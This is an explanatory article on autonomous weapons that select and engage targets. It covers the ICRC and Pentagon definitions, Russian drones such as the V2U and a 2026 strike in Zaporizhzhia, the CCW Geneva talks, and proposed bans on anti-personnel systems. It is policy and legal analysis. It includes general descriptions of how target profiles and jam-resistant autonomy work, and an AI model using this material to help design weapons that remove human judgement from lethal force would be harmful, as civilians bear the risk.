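# Calls for human control over weapons that select and engage targets

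## What are autonomous weapons, and who is trying to regulate them?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Selecting a target means choosing a particular object or person to attack, and engaging it means applying force to it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, defines the term this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the US Defense Department's directive on the subject, which uses almost the same words.

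The definition doesn't require artificial intelligence, or even a computer. The ICRC counts a landmine as a rudimentary autonomous weapon because the victim's presence sets it off. But a drone can take off and navigate by itself and still fall outside the definition if it strikes only targets its pilot has marked.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose a drone crew is hunting for tanks near a village. The crew first finds something, such as a dark shape under the trees, and then identifies it as a tank rather than a tractor. (Diplomats also use "identify" for the earlier job of describing what counts as a target, and the double meaning has caused trouble.) Next, the crew selects which tank to attack. If three are in view and one is beside a house with people in it, the crew might choose one of the other two. Finally, the crew engages the target by diving the drone at it and setting off the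 warhead. A person can do all of this by remote control, and software can now take over any part of it.

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes three Russian systems that divide targeting between people and software in different ways. The company ZALA Aero pairs a reconnaissance drone with an attack drone called the Lancet. The reconnaissance drone spots possible targets and sends video to a ground station, where people pick one and pass its coordinates and image to the Lancet. With the Molniya, a cheap aircraft made of foam and plywood, the operator locks on to an object through the camera and software steers the final approach, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The software follows a moving patch that stands out from its background and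 cannot tell a tank from a bus. The V2U searches for, identifies and selects targets by itself, using a camera and an onboard computer.

Of the three, only the V2U fits the definition. The ICRC expressly excludes software that locks on to a target somebody has already chosen, navigation aids, and programs that only recommend targets to a person. Soldiers call the Molniya's arrangement "last-mile autonomy", according to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, and both armies in Ukraine now use it routinely. Full autonomy is attractive at the front because jamming brings down many radio-controlled drones before they arrive. A drone without a radio link has no radio signal to jam and does not reveal its operator's location.

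An autonomous weapon selects targets by comparing what its sensors detect with a target profile. The profile is a general description in sensor data, such as the shape of a type of vehicle, its heat or radar signature, and its speed and direction. The person who activates the weapon accepts the profile, and therefore a whole class of possible targets. Which of them the weapon hits depends on what its sensors detect.

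A munition might patrol ten kilometres of road for two hours, searching for vehicles that match the profile of a military truck. Its user would know the profile, the stretch of road and the time limit, but not which truck will trigger the strike, exactly when or where it will happen, or who will be in the truck or walking past. The ICRC gives a harder case, in which soldiers have taken over ordinary utility trucks. A profile that fits those trucks will also fit trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

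The extent of this ignorance varies. The sound of a particular type of enemy submarine is hard to confuse with that of a merchant ship, and a weapon that listens for it within a small area for an hour has few possible outcomes. A broader target profile, a larger area or a longer period increases the number of possible outcomes.

### Where the human stands

Military writers sort weapons by a person's place in the "loop" of an attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on US policy puts "fire and forget" missiles in this category, because a person picks the target before launch even though nobody steers the missile afterwards. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets while an operator watches and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, a person activates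 the system and plays no further part. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out that these are not agreed legal categories, and that real control depends on whether the operator can step in before the weapon fires.

The second and third arrangements both count as autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition, because being able to stop an attack is not the same as choosing its target.

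Navies accept the second arrangement for a warship's close-in defence gun, the last protection against missiles that have got past all other defences. Its radar measures the speed and course of approaching objects, and in automatic mode the gun fires at any that match the profile of an incoming missile. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last five kilometres in about 17 seconds, which leaves little time to approve each burst. So the crew switches the gun on in times of danger, watches it, and stops it if something is wrong. Few other things approach a ship that fast over open water, so the crew has a fair idea of what the gun will hit.

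A loitering munition is a small aircraft that circles over an area, waits for a target and then destroys itself by diving into it. A pilot on the ground controls many of them throughout the flight. Israel's Harpy, which homes in on enemy radar signals, does not need a pilot, and its manufacturer describes it as fully autonomous. A person chooses the area and the kind of target and launches the Harpy, which then strikes whichever radar is transmitting when it passes. The person who launched it may be far away. Israel has exported the Harpy to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey, according to the Congressional Research Service.

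### Evidence of use

Armies already use some autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, they use them mostly against missiles and other projectiles, radars, and warships. Most of these weapons operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in one place, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception, and armies have scattered them with far less restraint.

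The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), in its March update, calls lethal autonomous weapon systems (usually shortened to LAWS, the term diplomats use in Geneva) "not yet in widespread development". Sources disagree on this largely because they define the weapons differently. The ICRC counts old devices along with new ones, while the Geneva talks, according to an older paper by the same service, do not cover existing weapons.

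Drones that hunt for targets on land where people live are new, and their use is much less certain. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" one, the V2U. The V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 still carried mobile-network modems, through which an operator could have reached them. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, but did have a small Nvidia computer able to run image-recognition software. The missing modem is good evidence that nobody steered these drones in their last minutes. By itself, it is weaker evidence that the drones picked their own targets, since a drone without a link could also be flying to fixed coordinates. For evidence that they did, Bondar relies on Ukrainian examination of the software and on how the drones behaved in combat.

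In the best-documented case, on 6 July 2026, Russian operators sent about six drones towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. None of them transmitted a radio signal. According to the Hindustan Times's account of a New York Times investigation, one drone's software then chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three people. Investigators found the same kind of Nvidia computer in the wreckage of two drones. It was not encrypted, so they could see which kinds of object the software had been trained to recognise and attack. Bondar told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

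The account is detailed, but it comes from Ukrainian officers, officials and forensic examiners, all on one side of the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian exile news site, adds that the reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode, and that the wreckage of the drone used in the fatal attack does not appear in the article. The drone never reached the propane tanks, so the claim that it was targeting them is an inference.

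What the software selected is also debatable. People chose the petrol station, so if the station was the target, they selected it and the software only found the aim point. But the software did the selecting if the target was a tank on the forecourt. Much of the later argument over wording is about distinctions this small.

Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. He also described recent tests of a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. His claim carries some weight because he was describing his own side's drones, not accusing an enemy, but it is still one man's statement. If it is true, the ICRC's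 description of present practice, in which such weapons attack objects and not people, was already out of date when published.

None of this amounts to mass use. In June 2025, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) still described the two armies as racing to develop and deploy drones with AI. According to Meduza's summary, until the recent experiments the armies had used machine vision at scale only for the last stretch of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. Ukraine's defence ministry reported in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, and added that a human decides whether to use the technology.

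Outsiders will find such assurances hard to check. As the Hindustan Times observes, a drone with last-mile autonomy and one that chooses its own target can share the same airframe, camera and computer. They differ in their software, which investigators will usually see only after a strike, if the wreckage survives.

### The law and the talks in Geneva

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, has no general treaty rule written for autonomous weapons. It applies to them all the same, as states reaffirmed in 2019, and three of its rules matter most here:

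- Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Wounded and surrendering soldiers are also off limits.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm to be expected from it would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions in attack means doing everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm to a minimum, and calling the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

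These duties fall on people. With an ordinary weapon, a commander can consider them for a known target at a known time. The ICRC argues that the user of an autonomous weapon must consider them beforehand for every strike the weapon might carry out, throughout the area and period in which it is active. Governments disagree about whether existing rules are enough for this or new ones are needed.

They have argued the point mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular arms, including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists 128 parties in *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025), including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine, but not Iran or North Korea.

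The parties held three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017. The group is open to every party to the treaty, and Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* notes that other states, international organisations and campaign groups may also attend. According to UNODA (2025), the group's recent mandate was to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant drafting the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. The group adopted such a text in September 2026, and in November the parties gave themselves two more years to work on an instrument.

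Consensus is weaker than unanimity because it requires only that no state formally objects, as Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. A government may let a text pass while putting its reservations on record. The rule helps keep military powers in the negotiations, including some that doubt the need for new law, because they cannot be outvoted, but it also lets any one of them stop the work. In November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting only if the meeting restricted the role of observers, and the parties ended up meeting informally, as Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. Similar frustration had earlier led willing governments to negotiate outside the CCW, where they produced the treaties that ban anti-personnel mines and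 cluster munitions.

A few non-governmental organisations have shaped the demands. Academics in robotics, philosophy and related fields founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, and it was calling for limits before diplomats took up the subject. Human Rights Watch has published legal arguments for a ban since 2012 and helped to found Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups that launched publicly in 2013. Article 36, a small British organisation named after the treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate. In a joint statement before the November meeting, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots blamed years of stalemate largely on states that had used the consensus rule to block progress.

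The ICRC differs somewhat from the campaigners because governments have given it a formal role in protecting the victims of war. It endorsed new binding rules in May 2021. In *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement to the GGE that August, it asked states to prohibit some autonomous weapons and strictly regulate all others.

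## Why do the demands name selecting and engaging targets?

A rule that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest needs a test for which weapons are autonomous. Around 2012, most people who worried about the subject talked about robots, but "robot" is a bad test because it includes bomb-disposal machines, which attack nobody, and excludes ordinary-looking torpedoes that may home in on a ship no person chose. Within four years, the Pentagon, campaigners and the ICRC all defined autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. Several governments preferred much narrower tests, which leave out nearly every weapon in service.

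### From robots to functions

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity* on 19 November 2012. The report sorted robots by how much humans were involved in their actions. It used the term "fully autonomous weapons" for robots that select targets and deliver force with no human input, and for those with a supervisor whose power to intervene was so limited that it hardly counted.

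Two days later the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its internal policy on autonomy in weapons. The Federation of American Scientists reported the directive's now familiar definition the following week: a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from a person. The definition does not refer to robots, so a missile, a ship's gun and a walking machine can all meet it. It also covers weapons under human supervision. A close-in defence gun with an alert crew is autonomous under the directive, whereas in *Losing Humanity* it would be fully autonomous only if the crew could do little to stop it.

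Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, discussed the subject in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He still wrote about robots, which he called "lethal autonomous robotics", but he defined them almost exactly as the Pentagon had. For Heyns, the important element was that the machine made the "choice" of target and of lethal force.

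The ICRC supplied the phrase that stuck. For its first expert meeting, in March 2014, it described autonomous weapons as those with autonomy in their "critical functions", which it listed as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. A second meeting in March 2016 brought together 20 states and 14 independent experts. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of that meeting, gives a shorter list of two functions, selecting and attacking, but packs more into each. Selecting includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. Attacking includes neutralising or damaging a target as well as destroying it. (Diplomats later pulled this bundle apart, and "identify" became the piece they fought over.)

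The definition does not depend on how sophisticated the weapon is. All three speakers in the session on definitions agreed that no clear line separates an "automated" weapon from an "autonomous" one, since both can run without a person after activation. The ICRC's own reason was that every weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself raises the same questions, however simple its software. These are whether it can do so within IHL in the circumstances its users intend, who is responsible if an attack breaks the law, and whether it is ethically acceptable to leave this to a machine.

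Some participants found the approach too broad because it covers weapons that states already regard as lawful. The ICRC answered that it was not using the definition to propose a ban. Another participant added that a broad definition lets people study existing weapons and find out what keeps them lawful.

A good example from the meeting is the Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system, or C-RAM, which protects military bases by shooting down incoming shells. It detects, tracks, selects and attacks targets by itself, but a commander decides when to switch it on and can switch it off at any time. Its computer receives constant updates on civilian and friendly flights and works out zones in which it may fire, and rounds that miss destroy themselves. A speaker said that nobody had reported harm to bystanders in 11 years. This is one person's account of a system used in favourable conditions,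 but it suggests that the ICRC was right to separate whether a weapon is autonomous from whether it is acceptable.

### Why movement and navigation stay out

Drones now fly, land and avoid obstacles without a pilot, and a layman might call any of them autonomous. The ICRC set these abilities aside in *Towards limits on autonomy in weapon systems*, its statement to the second meeting of the GGE in April 2018, arguing that the talks should deal with the functions most relevant to legal obligations and ethical concerns. IHL requires the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to make certain judgements when they launch one. Software that selects and attacks a target takes over the work to which those judgements apply. An autopilot only brings the weapon to a place, and somebody still has to decide whom or what to attack there.

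One case from the 2016 meeting fits this reasoning less neatly. A speaker imagined a ground robot with strict limits on what it may attack but complete freedom over its route. It could do a lot of damage by driving through a village on the way to its target. The speaker was surely right to conclude that programmers must limit the route too, but the route has no bearing on who chose the target. A human tank driver poses the same danger, and IHL already obliges armies to take constant care to spare civilians in all their operations, including movement.

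Navigation and target selection are harder to separate in a loitering munition, because where it flies determines what it will find. The concern is still the targets it may come across, and limits on the area and duration of an attack address that more directly than a rule about navigation could.

### The American directive

The Pentagon's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), remains the most precise official account of what counts as selecting a target. It defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. An officer who sends missiles against a column of enemy tanks that scouts have just reported has selected the targets, because the column is a specific group, even if software decides which missile hits which tank. An officer who sends the same missiles to find any tank of a certain model is using an autonomous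 weapon, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out, rank the chosen ones, time the shot and guide the munition to its target. Some homing missiles lock on after launch, when nobody can check what they have found. They also count as semi-autonomous if their crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. The same missile can therefore be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how its crew uses it.

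The American directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. The ICRC, by contrast, considers mines rudimentary autonomous weapons.

Weapons covered by the policy must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon. The service explains that human judgement doesn't require manual control of the weapon, but rather broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. An officer who launches a Harpy after careful planning could meet this standard without learning which radar it will strike.

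The standard is vague, but it comes with more specific requirements. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or ask the operator for further input. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before forces receive them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need.

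Supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles and ships against sudden attack are exempt from the review if they fire only at objects. The Department of Defense's 2012 text drew a similar boundary with its "exception of selecting humans as targets". A sentry gun that picks out people would therefore need senior approval, though no rule forbids it. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

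Horowitz also called the revision "not a major policy change", and the definition supports that description. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the department had kept the old definition but removed the word "human" before "operator". This removal has little effect because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. By law the Secretary must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change, so legislators may see a new text before the public does.

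A draft from the Senate Armed Services Committee would write the "appropriate levels" standard into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This would make the standard harder for a future administration to drop, but would not make it clearer.

### Governments that set the bar higher

Britain defined autonomous systems by their abilities. Lieutenant Colonel John Stroud-Turp of the Ministry of Defence explained its position at the ICRC's 2016 meeting, using definitions the ministry had published in 2011. Under these definitions, an automated system follows predefined rules with predictable results. An autonomous system understands "higher-level intent and direction", has a sophisticated perception of its surroundings, and chooses among courses of action to bring about a desired state.

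Stroud-Turp classed the Phalanx, a close-in gun for warships, as automated. By the same logic, the Harpy is also automated because it follows a rule about radar signals, and Russia's V2U most likely is too. No weapon in service counted as autonomous. The ministry also thought it extremely unlikely that technology would ever produce a machine that understood intent, so when it said it had no intention of developing autonomous weapons, it gave up nothing that it had or expected to have.

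The ministry had a practical reason for setting a high threshold. Stroud-Turp warned that pre-emptive rules could hold back work on automated defences and more precise weapons, and a high threshold would restrict neither. But it is a poor threshold for a legal rule, because people could argue for years over whether a given AI model "understands" an order while the weapon was in use. Britain later adopted different language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a Ministry of Defence policy that refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which again focuses on people.

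Russian usage in 2016 was similar to Britain's. Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center, a Moscow research institute, told the same meeting that Russia regarded its highly automated missiles, torpedoes and active-protection weapons as automatic, not autonomous. The defence ministry's online encyclopaedia had no entry for autonomous weapons, but it had one for "combat robot", a device with humanlike behaviour. Kozyulin supposed that only the third generation of combat robots, intelligent machines that existed as laboratory models, might count as autonomous weapons.

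France's definition of LAWS required a complete absence of human supervision. In a paper for the 2016 Geneva talks, France described them as future weapons with no link of communication or control to the military chain of command. They would move, adapt to their surroundings, and target and fire without human validation, and they would probably be able to learn by themselves. France held that no such weapon existed, so its definition excluded the Harpy and every ship's gun. The V2U is harder to classify. The later models have no modem, so nobody can reach them in flight, but soldiers in a chain of command launch them and decide where they go. The French wording leaves open whether that launch counts as a link.

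China's test is the most demanding. It gave the GGE a list of features in 2018 and used it again in a working paper of 2022, one of the documents listed in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). An "unacceptable" autonomous weapon has these features:

- It is lethal.
- No person intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
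- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expect.

The class apparently includes only weapons with all five features, so a weapon with an off switch falls outside it. So does a weapon whose software stays the same after launch, which excludes the V2U as far as anyone knows. The fourth feature narrows the class further, to weapons that strike without regard to the target, which IHL already forbids. China could support a ban on this class and keep every weapon that a sensible army would want. Its paper treats other autonomous weapons as acceptable if they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time. That condition has some substance, since a Harpy that nobody can recall would have trouble meeting it.

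### Agreement without a definition

Because the definitions differed so much, the GGE turned to principles that did not require one. It drew up ten in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019, and the parties to the CCW endorsed them that November. Under the principles, as Digital Watch summarises them, IHL continues to apply to LAWS, people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, and developers should assess and reduce risks when designing and testing weapons. Under the eleventh, the interaction between people and machines should ensure compliance with international law.

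None of the principles mentions selecting or engaging targets. The group concluded in the same year that people can exercise their responsibility "in various ways across the life-cycle" of a weapon. An engineer who tests the software and a general who approves the purchase both exercise some responsibility. An officer therefore can't learn from the principles whether a person must choose the target. Britain, China and the ICRC could all accept them and still believe their own definitions were right.

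The disagreement returned when the group tried to go further. Its work for 2020 ended without an agreed report on substance. In 2022 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other weapons with autonomous features. Few armies would want the weapons this proposal would outlaw. A V2U launched on an officer's order is not among them, so states would regulate it instead.

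In 2023, the United States and several allies, including Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea, proposed draft articles with a broad definition and narrow prohibitions. The definition is close to the one in the Pentagon's directive and covers ship's guns, the Harpy and the V2U. The prohibitions cover, for example, weapons designed to attack civilians or to cause excessive civilian harm in every engagement. An army that used a V2U against military vehicles would have to follow the articles' rules on precautions but could keep the weapon. Britain's support for the articles was a large change in its position on definitions but a much smaller change in what it was willing to give up.

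The table applies each definition to three existing weapons and one imaginary one. Britain itself classified the Phalanx, but most of the other entries in the British, French and Chinese rows are inferences from the wording of the definitions.

| Definition | Ship's close-in gun | Harpy | V2U | Self-learning machine that nobody can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2016 | In | In | In | In |
| US directive, 2023 | In | In | In | In |
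| Britain, 2011 | Out | Out | Probably out | In, if it understands intent |
| France, 2016 | Out | Out | Arguable | In |
| China, 2022 ("unacceptable") | Out | Out | Out | In, if it also kills indiscriminately |
| US-led draft articles, 2023 | In | In | In | In |

The GGE's May 2023 report settled none of this. According to Digital Watch, the group did agree that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and should not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law. Such limits make sense only for weapons whose users don't pick each target themselves, so in practice the group was writing rules for selecting and engaging targets before it had agreed to name those functions.

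### Is there a moment of selection to guard?

An advantage of the functional approach is that it applies to a drone, a gun or a submarine, with or without machine learning, and won't go out of date when the hardware changes. Its critics doubt that selection is a single event that a rule could keep under human control.

At the ICRC's 2016 meeting, Merel Ekelhof, then a researcher at VU University Amsterdam, accepted the ICRC's definition but argued that the debate overlooked how armies choose targets. NATO's targeting procedure has six phases. Commanders first set the objectives. Staff then develop possible targets and check them against the law and the rules of engagement, analyse which weapons would have the desired effect, and match weapons to targets. In the fifth phase a unit plans the strike in detail and carries it out, and in the sixth the staff assess the result.

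A Harpy selects its target in the fifth phase, after people have gathered intelligence, judged the risk to civilians, chosen the weapon and fixed the area it may search. Ekelhof concluded that people can remain in control through this process, although they have no direct control over the critical functions. If she is right, a rule that requires a person at the moment of selection may apply to the wrong step. A tired operator who approves a badly researched target adds little, and thorough planning may make the final approval unnecessary. The C-RAM is evidence for her view, since its safety depends on flight data, firing zones and self-destructing rounds rather than on a person selecting each shell.

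At the same meeting, Richard Moyes of Article 36 in effect replied that the law requires human judgement about each "attack", and that an attack must have limits in space and time. An attack may include several strikes on several objects, but a machine may not go on from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. If planning at headquarters were enough, a whole campaign could count as one attack, and a lawyer might approve it on its overall balance even if many of its strikes would be unlawful on their own. Moyes feared that autonomous weapons would stretch the idea of an attack in this way.

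Ekelhof's own account of the fifth phase supports Moyes's argument. In that phase, the unit repeats the earlier steps in more detail before it fires. With an ordinary weapon, somebody then considers a specific target, such as a truck on a particular road, and the people near it. With an autonomous weapon, the unit can repeat the steps only for an area and a type of target. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a paper for the GGE, traces the unpredictability of these weapons to the same gap in knowledge, since the user does not know the specific target or the time and place of the attack. Good planning can narrow this gap, but if a weapon searches a city for a day, planners cannot know in advance who will be beside the target.

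The process objection corrects the functional approach but doesn't defeat it. Autonomy in selecting and engaging targets shows which weapons need special attention, because they remove the last human judgement about a particular target, but it can't show how much control is enough. Moyes conceded that the law doesn't settle this either. In his example, a commander might reasonably treat a group of fighting vehicles in a known, bounded area as the object of one attack. As the vehicles spread out, the commander understands less about what surrounds each of them, and no rule fixes the point at which the commander's legal assessment becomes unreasonable.

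Ekelhof's argument also depends on people doing the planning, and she warned in 2016 that the possibility of machines dominating the targeting process should be taken seriously. The Pentagon now expects something similar. It revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to foresee "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may describe current practice, but the directive doesn't require it. According to the doctrine, the speed of future war may also force American troops to adopt "completely autonomous systems".

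*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the whole software chain that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Ekelhof did not draw this conclusion. The proposal keeps the two functions, selecting and engaging, but drops the assumption that they happen inside the drone. It would also close a loophole, because an army could otherwise move the selecting to a server, send each drone out with a target already assigned, and describe the drone as a weapon that selects nothing.

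## What do campaigners and experts want banned, and why?

Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and the ICRC want to ban only some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, so navies could keep their close-in guns. The proposed bans cover weapons that nobody can use with meaningful human control, weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which attack people directly. All three groups demand the last of these bans, but they word the others differently, which affects which weapons an army would have to give up.

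### The wording of the bans

Human Rights Watch asked the GGE for an explicit prohibition on systems that "inherently lack meaningful human control". Loosely, control is meaningful if people understand a weapon and its surroundings well enough to judge each use of force, and can limit or stop it. The organisation was flexible about the wording and would have accepted "context-appropriate human judgment and control", the phrase in the draft at the time. That draft already obliged states to keep such control, but it did not forbid weapons that make control impossible. A duty of control falls mainly on the commander in the field, whereas a ban would stop a ministry from buying the weapon. The word "inherently" limits the ban to weapons that no crew could control anywhere, so it would not cover an ordinary weapon that a careless crew leaves running.

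The ICRC has called since May 2021 for a ban on unpredictable weapons. In its position that month, it described these as weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained" because of their design or how people use them. For example, a weapon that searches for radars may be predictable over the open sea but unpredictable over a busy port.

The legal basis for this ban is a long-standing rule of IHL, which forbids weapons that attackers cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit. The ICRC argues that a weapon is unlawful under this rule if its user cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, since using it amounts to "blind firing". The ICRC worries most about software that keeps learning after activation, and about swarms, in which many drones react to each other and can behave in ways that nobody designed. A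 commander could predict such a swarm's behaviour only in terms of probabilities.

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", but "sufficiently" is vague. Its examples of weapons that are likely to be unpredictable include those that "incorporate machine learning", with no exception for software that stays fixed after training. Read literally, this would ban Russia's V2U drone. But an army can predict how often a trained network will mistake a bus for a tank by testing it on thousands of images, even if no engineer can explain a particular mistake. If the ban required an explanation of every output, it would cover almost all modern image recognition. The ICRC seems to want a milder rule, under which users should know how the sensors work, what the target profile contains, and how the weapon might err or malfunction.

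Nobody has meaningful control over a weapon with unpredictable effects, so Human Rights Watch's ban would cover most of what the ICRC's does, and it might cover more. For example, a gun in a fenced, empty zone could work exactly as its makers expect even if nobody can switch it off. Its effects are predictable, so the ICRC would restrict it rather than ban it, and those restrictions include a requirement that people can deactivate the weapon. Human Rights Watch could argue that its ban covers the gun because the gun lacks meaningful control by design.

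Positions on anti-personnel weapons differ much less. In its August 2026 briefing for governments, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, the Stop Killer Robots coalition complained that states had not dealt with these weapons, which it said "must be prohibited".

| | Weapons without meaningful human control | Unpredictable weapons | Weapons that target people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots, August 2026 | Wants "cornerstone rules" on control | No separate ban | Ban |
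| Human Rights Watch, to the GGE | Ban if the lack of control is inherent | Wants a duty to keep effects predictable and explainable | Ban |
| ICRC, May 2021 | No separate ban; wants supervision and a means of stopping the weapon | Ban | Ban |
| ICRC, August 2026 | Wants to keep the draft's duties of control | Wants to keep the draft's ban on using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Ban, through a new paragraph |

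### Paragraph 35 bis

The draft that went to the GGE's last session, in August and September 2026, contained no ban on anti-personnel weapons. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed adding one as paragraph 35 bis. The new paragraph would prohibit states "in all circumstances" from developing and using LAWS that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons".

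The wording about triggers closely follows the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which defines an anti-personnel mine by what sets it off. The ban would apply to any weapon triggered by a person's presence, whatever its software recognises. That includes a gun that fires at anything warm in a doorway, even though it contains no description of a human being. The wording about profiles covers software that detects people by their outline, gait, face or body heat.

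Both descriptions apply to weapons "designed or used" in this way. A sentry gun built to shoot intruders would break the rule by design, and a drone built to hunt vehicles would break it if a soldier loaded a profile of a walking man. The ban would apply even under supervision, such as an alert guard beside the sentry gun who could stop it at any moment. By contrast, the Pentagon's directive requires only senior approval for the same gun.

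Paragraph 35 bis would still let a pilot pick out a soldier on a screen and have software steer the drone into him, because a person has selected the target. It would also allow a missile that searches for tanks, even though tanks have crews. It does not cover people who die beside a target. If investigators are right that the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia was aiming at propane tanks, the paragraph would not have applied to that attack, although three people died. The ICRC's companion proposal, to limit targets to military objectives by nature, would have applied.

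Some target profiles fall between people and objects. Motorcycles, rifles and handheld radios are objects, but a moving motorcycle has a rider, and soldiers carry rifles and radios. Lawyers could disagree about whether such profiles "represent" persons or equipment, and an army that wanted to get around the ban would probably start with this ambiguity. Paragraph 35 bis leaves another gap because it mentions only development and use, whereas the Mine Ban Treaty forbids production, stockpiling and transfer. A government might conclude that it could buy such weapons abroad and store them.

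Protecting people more strictly than objects has precedents. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and a 1995 CCW protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently but not lasers for use against equipment. According to the ICRC, such bans have not hindered the development or use of the versions meant for objects. The ICRC also thinks bans work best before armies field a weapon, as happened with blinding lasers, because no army has to give it up. If Fedorov is right that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode in 2024, there is already less chance of banning such weapons before armies field them.

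### The legal argument

The legal case against anti-personnel autonomous weapons has three premises:

1. An attacker may strike a person only after judging that this person is a lawful target at that moment.
2. The judgement depends on conduct, intention and context, which nobody can reduce to a target profile.
3. The user of an autonomous weapon activates it before knowing whom it will strike, and from then on only the profile separates lawful targets from protected people.

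It follows that the weapon will sometimes strike people whom the law protects, and its user cannot know beforehand when.

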